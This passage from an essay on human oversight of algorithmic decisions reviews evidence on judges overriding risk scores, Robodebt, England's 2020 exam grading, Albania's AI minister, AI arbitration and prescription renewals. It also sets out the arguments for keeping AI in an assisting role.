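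Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found something similar in Virginia, where judges received risk scores for felony sentencing (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences, but judges used the scores less over time, and the state did not get the public safety gains the tool's designers expected. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants with high scores. They may have misjudged the risk, or deliberately punished young people less because they are less to blame. Sentencing has several purposes, so departing from a risk score is not necessarily an error.

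Judges in Harris County, Texas, also rejected much of the advice they received. A federal judge found that they had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. Part of the case against the county's bail system was that judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

The same rule can produce unequal results when some judges follow its recommendation and others don't. In the March 2024 version of her Kentucky study, Albright found that the recommendation against money bail increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates.

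Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general, rather than because individual judges overrode it more often for Black defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically clear. For every 10-point increase in the share of Black defendants a judge saw, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller. Judges in such places may have expected less political protection from the recommendation, though the relationship between the share of Black defendants and judges' responses was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

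An auditor who checked each judge separately might therefore find that nearly all of them treated Black and white defendants alike, even though the racial gap across the state had grown.

### When an override helps

Suppose a score is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An official overrides it in 20 cases, and in 12 of these the score was right. Those 12 decisions are now wrong and the other eight are right, which leaves 80 − 12 + 8 = 76 correct decisions. Overrides improve accuracy only if the score was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

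That is hard because only a fifth of the score's outputs are wrong. An official who picked 20 cases at random would correct about four mistakes. The official in the example corrected eight, twice as many as expected by chance, but still made the results worse.

A more accurate score makes the test even harder to pass. If the score is right in 95 of 100 cases, there are only five mistakes to correct, so an official who overrides ten or more cases can't increase the number of correct decisions even if she catches all five.

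The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a court may not accept. If the eight corrections each spared someone a needless stay in jail, and the 12 new mistakes each led to a missed court date, 76 correct decisions could be better than 80.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020 and overrode the algorithm in 18% of them.

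Some overrides reflect policy rather than skill, because a judge may want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how often the defendants each judge released missed court or were rearrested. They compared this rate with an estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

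These figures are estimates, because they depend on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers inferred that behaviour from the most lenient judges' cases, a method similar to Kleinberg's. Without this method, allowing for every possible behaviour by jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other estimation methods gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible.

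The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court can't identify the better ones by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar amounts of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and worse judges differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted, such as a threat to a victim. These judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

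The judges had few chances to learn anything useful from the defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. In a court with full hearings, more than 10% of judges might improve on the algorithm, but the hearings might also give judges more irrelevant impressions.

Judges' willingness to follow the algorithm also depended on elections. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards the judges returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct by defendants had hardly changed. This fits Albright's view that judges use recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. If so, officials agreeing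 with a tool more often is poor evidence that they have come to trust it.

Employers may face a similar problem when they give managers discretion. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode test-based recommendations ended up with worse hires.

### Two scores for the same applicant

If an official really makes the decision, an arbitrary change in the software's advice shouldn't alter many outcomes. Lee and colleagues tested this at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models of about equal accuracy on slightly different sets of past applications, because deliberately giving some applicants worse scores would have been unethical. For each of 19,545 applications, they showed admissions officers the score from one model, chosen at random.

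Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 according to their chances of admission, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Of these applicants, 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.42 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions largely did not depend on which score they saw.

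The result is reassuring, though less precise than you might expect from an experiment of this size. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Because so few applicants get in, an increase of 1.1 points would raise the chances of an applicant with the lower score by about a quarter. But there was no sign of an effect among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, for whom a boost would matter most.

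Applicants with higher scores got in more often, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were built to predict admission, so the same pattern would appear even if officers had never looked at the scores. The university wanted the scores to help officers decide which files to read first, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because it had no group without scores. The experiment does suggest that officers made their own decisions, but it can't show whether those decisions were good, because there is no agreed test of who deserved a place.

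### Catching wrong scores in child protection

A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging about officials' ability to notice mistakes. Workers there who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide whether the county should investigate. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and others, who found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

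In a separate study by Cheng and others, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9% with workers making the decisions, and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. Discretion, which widened a disparity in Kentucky, can therefore also reduce one, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate.

The workers may have succeeded partly because they had spoken to the caller and could compare the score with what they had heard. The mid-Atlantic judges mostly read a report that included the algorithm's recommendation. The studies don't test this explanation, and the two groups also differ in training and the kinds of decisions they make.

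### Green's objection to human oversight

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that agencies often make things worse when they answer critics of an unreliable tool by promising that an official will check its output. In his view, people can't do the checking that human oversight policies expect of them, so these policies legitimise flawed tools without fixing them. An agency that couldn't defend letting a tool decide alone may win approval for it by adding a reviewer who catches few of its mistakes, and can then blame the reviewer if someone is harmed.

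Some of the evidence supports the first step of this argument. Besides the laboratory findings on automation bias, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges also overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases, but they replaced fairly good predictions with worse ones, whereas Green worries about officials accepting a bad tool's mistakes. The Allegheny workers did at least some of the checking that Green considers unrealistic.

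Defenders of human oversight reply that agencies can improve it with training, more time, better selection of cases and recorded reasons. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. They base this on their survey and court data but haven't tested whether such training works. More time could also help judges who now decide before a five-minute hearing, if they use it to learn something relevant.

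Selecting cases would mean asking officials to review only those where they are likely to have information the tool lacks, such as a bail case with a specific warning from a pretrial officer. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably tell which ones, and a smaller court would have even less data.

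Written reasons would let a supervisor check whether the facts officials cite predict anything. But officials may correct fewer mistakes if only corrections require extra work, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Needing a supervisor's approval didn't stop the Allegheny workers from treating wrong scores differently, so the extra work may be manageable when officials are confident in their own information.

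These replies show that Green's objection doesn't apply to every system, but they don't justify a policy that merely requires an official to sign off on the decision. Review worked in one agency and mostly failed in another, so an agency should test whether its reviewers catch a doubtful tool's mistakes before it cites their review to defend the tool.

### Draft rulings for judges

All the systems described so far gave the official a score or a short recommendation, but the newest ones give a judge a ready-to-use text. In March 2026, Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the US, began a pilot that gives civil judges software to process the parties' filings and draft tentative rulings. Courts in at least ten states have similar programmes, according to a Kolmogorov Law press release, which is not an official account of the pilot.

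California courts post a tentative ruling the day before the hearing and adopt it unless one of the parties asks to argue the case. If software drafts the ruling, the judge approves it without reading the filings, and neither party objects, the software's draft becomes the court's ruling. The parties may not know that AI was involved, since Kolmogorov Law found no California rule that requires courts to tell them. In the firm's small survey of Californians, 91% wanted courts to disclose AI use, and 64% would be uncomfortable with AI summarising the filings and drafting a tentative ruling in a lawsuit involving their business.

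More than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once in their work, law professor Harry Surden said at a conference covered in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many rely on AI drafts, since it would include a judge who once asked a chatbot to shorten a paragraph. At the same event, Judge Yvonne Campos described a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County. Only 10% to 12% responded, and several judges who had tried AI had stopped using it because it produced inaccurate information.

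Judges remain responsible for what they sign. Campos cited a March 2026 decision in which a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. She took it as a warning that judges could face discipline for approving AI-generated work unchecked. But panellists also described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings, which leaves less than two and a half minutes per case if the morning lasts four hours. Disputes with written rulings probably get more time, but the time pressure that leads judges to use drafts also makes it harder to check them.

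Kolmogorov Law describes a process in which the judge reviews and edits each draft, but gives no figures for how often judges change one. Such figures would need to distinguish changes to the outcome from changes to the wording, because correcting a comma and reversing the result both count as edits.

A low rate of changes would also be ambiguous, because the drafts might be good or the judges might not be reading them closely. Judges have long worked from drafts by human clerks, so a court could compare how often they change the outcome in clerks' drafts and in machine drafts. Even then, it would have to check a sample of unchanged rulings against the original filings for important facts that the drafts left out.

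### When the supporting role is real

In practice, a machine plays a supporting role when the official examines enough of the evidence to form a separate view, has time to do so, and can act on that view without penalty. The judge in Dane County seems to have met this standard, since she disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations she saw. The supporting role is nominal when the official knows the case only through the software's output, or when disagreeing takes so much more work than agreeing that hardly anyone does it.

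This standard concerns who makes the decision, not how good it is. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges were clearly deciding for themselves, and more defendants missed court or were arrested again as a result. A court therefore has to measure separately whether its judges decide independently of the software and whether doing so improves their decisions.

The method used in the admissions experiment could help answer the first question. A court could have two equally good systems draft rulings in the same cases, select the cases where the drafts reach opposite results, and give the judge one of the two drafts at random. A judge who has examined the filings should seldom reach a ruling that depends on which draft she received. If her rulings usually match the draft, the software is in effect deciding those cases.

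## Cases in which a machine was given the decision

In the field studies, a judge or caseworker could follow the machine's advice or ignore it. Some institutions have instead let a formula or an AI system decide cases, or announced that they would. Two of the best-documented failures are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on simple division, and England's 2020 exam grades, which came from a statistical model. Neither used modern AI, but in both cases people received a result that no official had worked out for them.

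### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government compared welfare records with tax records and demanded repayment from people it had supposedly overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only totals for longer periods, so the scheme spread each total evenly across its period. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who advised the later royal commission explains that this assumed steady earnings all year. Many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and for students the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

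Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while claiming a benefit, then works for the other 13 and earns $2,000 in each. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The average makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed, so she seems to owe money even though she reported her income truthfully. To clear herself, she has to find old payslips.

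The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages at most about $4,300 per person. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

People could appeal, and many of those who did won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that ruled against income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the government kept using the same calculation for everyone else. Human review of individual cases was therefore a poor way to correct a faulty rule, especially for people who paid without appealing.

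In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the commission's main findings were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

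### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled exams. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to adjust the estimates, largely so that each school's results would resemble those of earlier years.

In a simplified example, two of a school's 20 maths students usually get an A, so the model gives an A to the two students the teacher ranked highest this year. If four students would have earned an A in the exam, the other two get a lower grade. The model can be about right for most schools and still give those two students the wrong grade.

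The model lowered tens of thousands of A-level results. According to The Independent's *A-level exam chaos*, it appeared to penalise bright students from disadvantaged schools in particular, as one would expect from a method that relied on a school's past results. Within days of publishing the results, the authorities backed down and let students keep the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* concedes that the approach "did not command public confidence".

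Under the new rule, no student could get a lower grade than before, so the relief that followed doesn't show that people trusted teachers more than the model. Ofqual had introduced the model to stop teachers from awarding what it called "implausibly high" marks. More generous grades disadvantaged others, such as students from other years who had to compete with the class of 2020.

It was also unclear who could overrule the model. At a hearing of the House of Commons Education Committee, a witness explained that Ofqual had to carry out the education secretary's policy unless it directly contradicted Ofqual's legal duties, which included making sure the public had confidence in grades. The committee's chair still had to ask who had authority over which decisions. Ofqual or the minister could change everyone's results at once, but a student who had not sat an exam had little evidence to prove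 that her own grade was wrong.

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation warned in *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) that the affair had damaged confidence in statistical models beyond exams, and that a backlash was now a greater risk "regardless of how ‘right’ the algorithm may be". It was also concerned that public bodies had become less willing to use models. If a public body abandons a model that would have improved a service, the people who lose out will probably never know. The report gives the regulator's judgments, not survey results, so it doesn't show how far trust fell or for how long.

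### What an inquiry can establish

Official inquiries are good at finding out who knew what. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). With this evidence, it could examine how the government had handled warnings and complaints, which no survey or experiment could have done.

In both cases, most of the blame fell on ministers and senior officials. This doesn't refute Green's concern that agencies will blame the person who checks the machine, because neither scheme depended on one official to approve each result. When a single reviewer misses a mistake, the agency may discipline her without a public inquiry.

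An inquiry can't establish how people would have decided instead. A caseworker who had to average incomes would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. One who had to telephone the employer first might have found the true figures, but might also have handled so few cases that real overpayments went uncollected. For the exam grades, the teachers' estimates are the human alternative, but there are no exam results to check either set of grades against. The commission's figure of 400,000 people can't be compared with a figure for human error either, because nobody held a similar inquiry into the mistakes that welfare staff make by hand.

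### Albania's minister for tenders

In Albania, the case for letting a machine decide rested openly on distrust of officials. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot for government services, as an AI minister. He said it would make all decisions on public tenders and keep them "100-percent corruption-free", Dawn reported. He argued that Albania is "a country of cousins" where everyone knows someone, whereas technology has no friends. The problem he described was real, as several former ministers were in prison or on trial at the time, according to Tirana Times.

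Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Almost a year after the announcement, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

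Diella seems to have decided no tenders by mid-November 2026. A headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) announced on October 7 that the use of AI in procurement would begin in autumn 2026. The government's account, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026), gives the target as autumn 2027. Both describe the use of AI as still to come. An IT expert interviewed by DW also saw no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

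The plans that Rama presented in November are more modest than his first announcement. AI would analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a virtual file on each business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. A second system, Gjoni, would join Diella. Rama also promised that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning" (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). This safeguard is sensible, but by offering it Rama concedes that bidders won't trust a result just because a machine produced it.

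Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that they have charged the director and deputy director but indicted nobody, and that the suspect tenders do not include the building of Diella. The accusations are unproven, but they expose a weakness in Rama's argument. The people who choose the software's data and rules still have relatives they could favour, so a bidder who distrusts the government would have to trust whoever runs the system. El País describes Albanians' scepticism turning to indignation after the arrests, but this is a journalist's impression, and there is no survey to compare it with.

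Thirty-nine opposition MPs challenged the presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister, Diella. The Constitutional Court rejected their request on October 8, 2026, mainly because the decrees set no general rule that it could review and the MPs lacked standing. In its reasons, published a month later, the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently (Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026)). Responsibility always stays with the official to whom the law gives the power, so Diella can legally only assist the officials whose honesty Rama had questioned.

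The Albanian case shows that a leader could win attention by promising to replace distrusted officials with AI. There is no evidence yet on whether AI would make Albanian tenders less corrupt or whether losing bidders would accept its decisions.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private proceedings for settling disputes, has a system that does produce decisions. It launched its "AI arbitrator" in 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses, only documents. Both sides must agree to use it. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the steps:

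1. The parties upload their claims and evidence, and the AI summarises the case.
2. Both parties check the summary and comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, and confirms the structure for the legal analysis.
4. The AI analyses the case and drafts an award.
5. The human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the outcome, changes them if necessary, and issues the award.

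The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that "no case is decided solely by AI." An AAA official quoted in Akin's *International Arbitration* says the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award. The human arbitrator is therefore one of Baum and Laux's "gates", but because the AI proposes the outcome first, the arrangement may be closer in substance to AI that decides with human review.

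The second step is the most useful part of the design because two opponents check the AI's summary, and each has a reason to notice if it leaves out a fact that helps their side. According to this description, neither has a similar chance to correct the draft award, so catching errors at that stage depends on the human arbitrator alone.

In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, Omer Er points out that when a machine has already written the reasoning, the arbitrator assesses it instead of deciding afresh. He warns against the arbitrator becoming a "passive endorser" and expects losing parties to challenge awards by arguing that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. A Canadian court has set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises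 the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no obvious errors.

The AAA's early tests suggest savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. These are the provider's own estimates, and they don't show whether the awards are as good or how often arbitrators change the proposed outcome.

The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Despite the title, this doesn't establish that experience builds trust, because people who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it. The report also doesn't cover the builders and suppliers whose money is at stake, though they chose the process, unlike the people who received Robodebt notices.

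### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The system asks patients about their health and either renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. The trial excludes controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers. Under the original plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew medicines in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

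The trial would move from AI that decides with human review to AI alone, one class at a time. That is further than most Americans would go, since only 17% of Pew's respondents accepted refills by AI with nobody checking. But like Kentucky's automatic release programme, the trial lets software approve the straightforward cases and leaves the difficult ones to a person, so a patient shouldn't lose a medicine on the system's decision alone. The system could still renew a prescription that a doctor would have stopped, for example because of a side effect that the patient didn't mention. A review of the first 250 renewals could easily miss a mistake that occurs once in a thousand. If each renewal independently carried that risk, there would be about a 78% chance of no such mistake among the 250.

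### Baseball's appeal to the machine

Major League Baseball faced a similar choice with much lower stakes and much better data. Cameras can measure within seconds whether a pitch crossed the strike zone, so the league could have automated every call. In 2023, it tested this at Triple-A, the level just below the majors, where teams played some games each week with fully automated calls and others with a challenge system.

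The league chose the challenge system for the major leagues, starting with the 2026 season. The umpire calls every pitch, the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately appeal to the machine, and the machine's call is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that it wins. Catchers still get some use from making a borderline pitch look like a strike, a skill that full automation would have made worthless.

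In a trial during 2025 spring training, teams made about four challenges a game and won about half. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so this doesn't mean that umpires got half of all their calls wrong. The limit on failed challenges also gives players a reason to save them for pitches that matter.

Baseball uses the machine to correct the umpire, whereas most rules for institutions let a person overrule the machine. This avoids the problem with the bail judges, whose overrides often replaced a good prediction with a worse one. A baseball challenge can hardly make a call worse, measured against the official strike zone, because the call changes only if the player is right. Otherwise the call stands and the team loses a challenge.

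The arrangement works because the machine measures the thing in dispute, and because the person affected sees the call and can appeal at once. Bail and sentencing don't meet the first condition, but some routine decisions do, such as whether an official added up a claimant's wages correctly. A benefits office could let claimants appeal that sum to software, provided the software used their actual income for each fortnight.

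## The argument that AI should only assist, and the replies

Supporters of a general limit on AI hold that it should have only a supporting role in every high-stakes institutional decision, such as whether an agency stops someone's benefit. They worry about what follows from a calculation, and few people would mind if software settled a dispute about the sum itself. Supporters defend the limit with at least five arguments, which don't all support the same rule. Some are reasons to have a person catch mistakes, others are reasons to have a person take the blame, and a few would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

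### Public trust

The most familiar argument is about acceptance:

1. Courts and agencies can do their work only if people accept their decisions.
2. People accept decisions by humans more readily than decisions by AI.
3. Humans must therefore make the decisions.

The first premise has good support, since people obey the law partly because they find its procedures fair. Chen and colleagues also cite the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought that courts differ from other institutions because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Anyone who believes that a machine can't respond to an argument will see a hearing before a machine as a pretence.

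The second premise is true only on average. The fairness gap varies with the task, and an AI judge that offers a hearing and understandable reasons can be rated about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. Chen and colleagues therefore think the procedural fairness objection "may not be decisive". Gallup's survey of patients also suggests that public opinion is a better reason for keeping a person involved than for limiting AI to advice.

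Public opinion can also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. If it did, an argument based on public preference would require judges to let software decide cases. Most people who want AI only to assist would reject that conclusion, so they must have a reason other than public preference.

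A popular decision can also be a bad one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the tool under pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. Residents had good reason to distrust officials after lead had contaminated their drinking water. But the city had to dig more holes for each defective pipe it found, and some families presumably lived with defective pipes for longer. Low public acceptance is a good reason to introduce AI slowly and explain it well, but it does little to justify permanently limiting AI to an assisting role.

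### Judgment and doubt

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, even if computers could do them. He had written ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a clinic, but he thought that some decisions call for judgment that comes from living a human life, and that people should keep those decisions for themselves. Showing that computers decide accurately therefore doesn't refute his argument.

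Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues in a 2026 article for The Conversation that AI deals with the quantity of uncertainty, while jurors must also attend to its quality. American jurors may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Two jurors might each be 95% sure that a man committed a robbery, one because she feels that nobody can be certain about the past, and the other because he thinks the main witness was hiding something. Only the doubt about the witness is a reason to keep deliberating or to acquit, but a program that reported "95%" for both jurors would not show this difference.

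Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Q. Whitman, who traces the reasonable-doubt standard to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge and punish because they believed this was God's task. She thinks jurors' unease is valuable because it reminds them of their responsibility. She also thinks a verdict expresses their willingness to be accountable for the punishment. This second claim is harder to accept, because American jurors don't normally have to explain a verdict to anyone, and Whitman himself suggests that unanimity lets twelve people spread the moral burden among themselves. Juries are therefore a poor example of people being held accountable for a decision, though they do show people feeling responsible for it.

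The best reply to both Weizenbaum and Chakravarti comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He would assess judges by the quality of their rulings, regardless of how they reach them. He imagines two AI judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules written by its programmers. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against earlier cases instead of following rules. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's or the average human's, Volokh thinks we should prefer Robby.

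The disagreement is about whether how a decision is made is part of what people want from it. In diagnosis it mostly isn't, because a patient wants to know what is wrong with her. But a conviction also condemns the defendant on behalf of a community, and arguably only members of the community can do that. Weizenbaum's argument is therefore much stronger for a murder trial than for checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit. It also counts against hurried human decisions, since a judge with too many cases can't think through her doubts in many of them.

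Some lawyers make a claim that sounds like Weizenbaum's but, unlike his, could be disproved by a better model. Crootof (2019) argues in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that AI is particularly ill-suited to balancing values, which judges often have to do. Katz and Zamir's experiments support this for the models they tested, which largely ignored either justice or the law, depending on their instructions.

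### Someone to answer for the decision

Imagine that a hospital lets an AI system decide who gets a scan first, and it puts a woman with a tumour last. The developer never saw her case, the hospital bought a system that regulators had approved, and her doctor had no part in the ranking. When she asks who is responsible, each of them can plausibly point to someone else. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and it is the basis of a third argument:

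1. An institution that seriously harms someone owes that person reasons, and someone must bear the blame if the decision was wrong.
2. An AI can't bear blame, and the people around it may not have known or controlled what it would do.
3. If AI decides, there may be nobody to answer for the decision.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing this idea with two more precise ones. These are, roughly, epistemic responsibility gaps, where people can't find out who was responsible, and control misalignments, where the wrong people have control. The two problems need different remedies, so better records might help the hospital trace what went wrong, but they wouldn't give the doctor any control over the ranking.

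One reply is that an institution can decide in advance who will answer for its system. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes shared responsibility for medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could close the gap simply by declaring themselves responsible. A declaration can settle who pays compensation or resigns. But a minister who accepts responsibility for a million decisions she never saw isn't to blame in the same way as an official who ignored the evidence before him.

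Robodebt suggests that the gap is not inevitable, since the royal commission could still blame the ministers and senior officials who had chosen the formula and kept using it. But that took years and a public inquiry, and a person who gets a false debt notice needs someone to answer for it within weeks. The argument is therefore a strong reason to name a responsible official for every system, but a weaker reason to have an official decide every case.

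The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), is more concerned with reasons than with blame. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people can do in response. He leaves aside the worry that governments collect data in secret. His concern is that people can't understand the systems that govern them:

1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must let people take part in and understand them.
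2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. Even if a small group knew best what to do, its rule wouldn't be legitimate if it couldn't justify its decisions in terms other people could follow.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. Staff used to store similar goods together, so anyone could find a book by looking among the other books. In some large warehouses, an algorithm now assigns each item to wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public offices could end up the same way, with officials who are present but can't manage without the software.

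Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders, because people who are subject to a coercive decision must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind it. He doubts that governments can easily build systems that allow this. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that even their programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm usually depends on several older ones.

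Danaher's argument is weak support for the view that AI should only assist. His definition of algocracy includes systems in which people still make the final decision, so an official who follows a recommendation she can't understand is part of the problem he describes. A law that allowed AI to advise but not to decide would still let her do this, and it would also ban decisions made by a simple, fully published formula.

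He also doesn't want governments to abandon algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss. They might also treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious prejudices, as long as programmers don't build the same prejudices into the code. He looks at four ways to keep people involved, including human review, and doubts any one would be enough, though a combination might be.

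*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that being hard to understand makes a system illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties towards the public. If that is right, an agency could legitimately use a complex model as long as each claimant got an explanation she could check and an effective way to challenge the result. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggests that human judges don't always provide that much, because the defendant's character affected their decisions in ways they didn't explain.

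### Judges who could face judgment themselves

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same process and the same penalties. They call this ideal "role-reversibility" and consider it one of the best reasons for keeping juries, since a juror in a theft trial could one day be on trial for theft. They think courts will be ready for robot judges once robots can be defendants too, but an AI can't go to prison, so it shouldn't judge people who can.

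A later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that some kinds of judgment should remain human even if machines become better by every practical measure. It adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. Mercy seems to require someone who could punish and chooses not to. A programmer could tell a system to shorten sentences for seriously ill defendants, but a defendant who met that condition would only be getting what the rule gave him.

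There is a little evidence that people see it this way, since players in the punishment game thought a mild penalty was fairer when a human judge chose it. But the computer in that game picked penalties at random, so the result may not apply to an AI that gave a good reason for being lenient.

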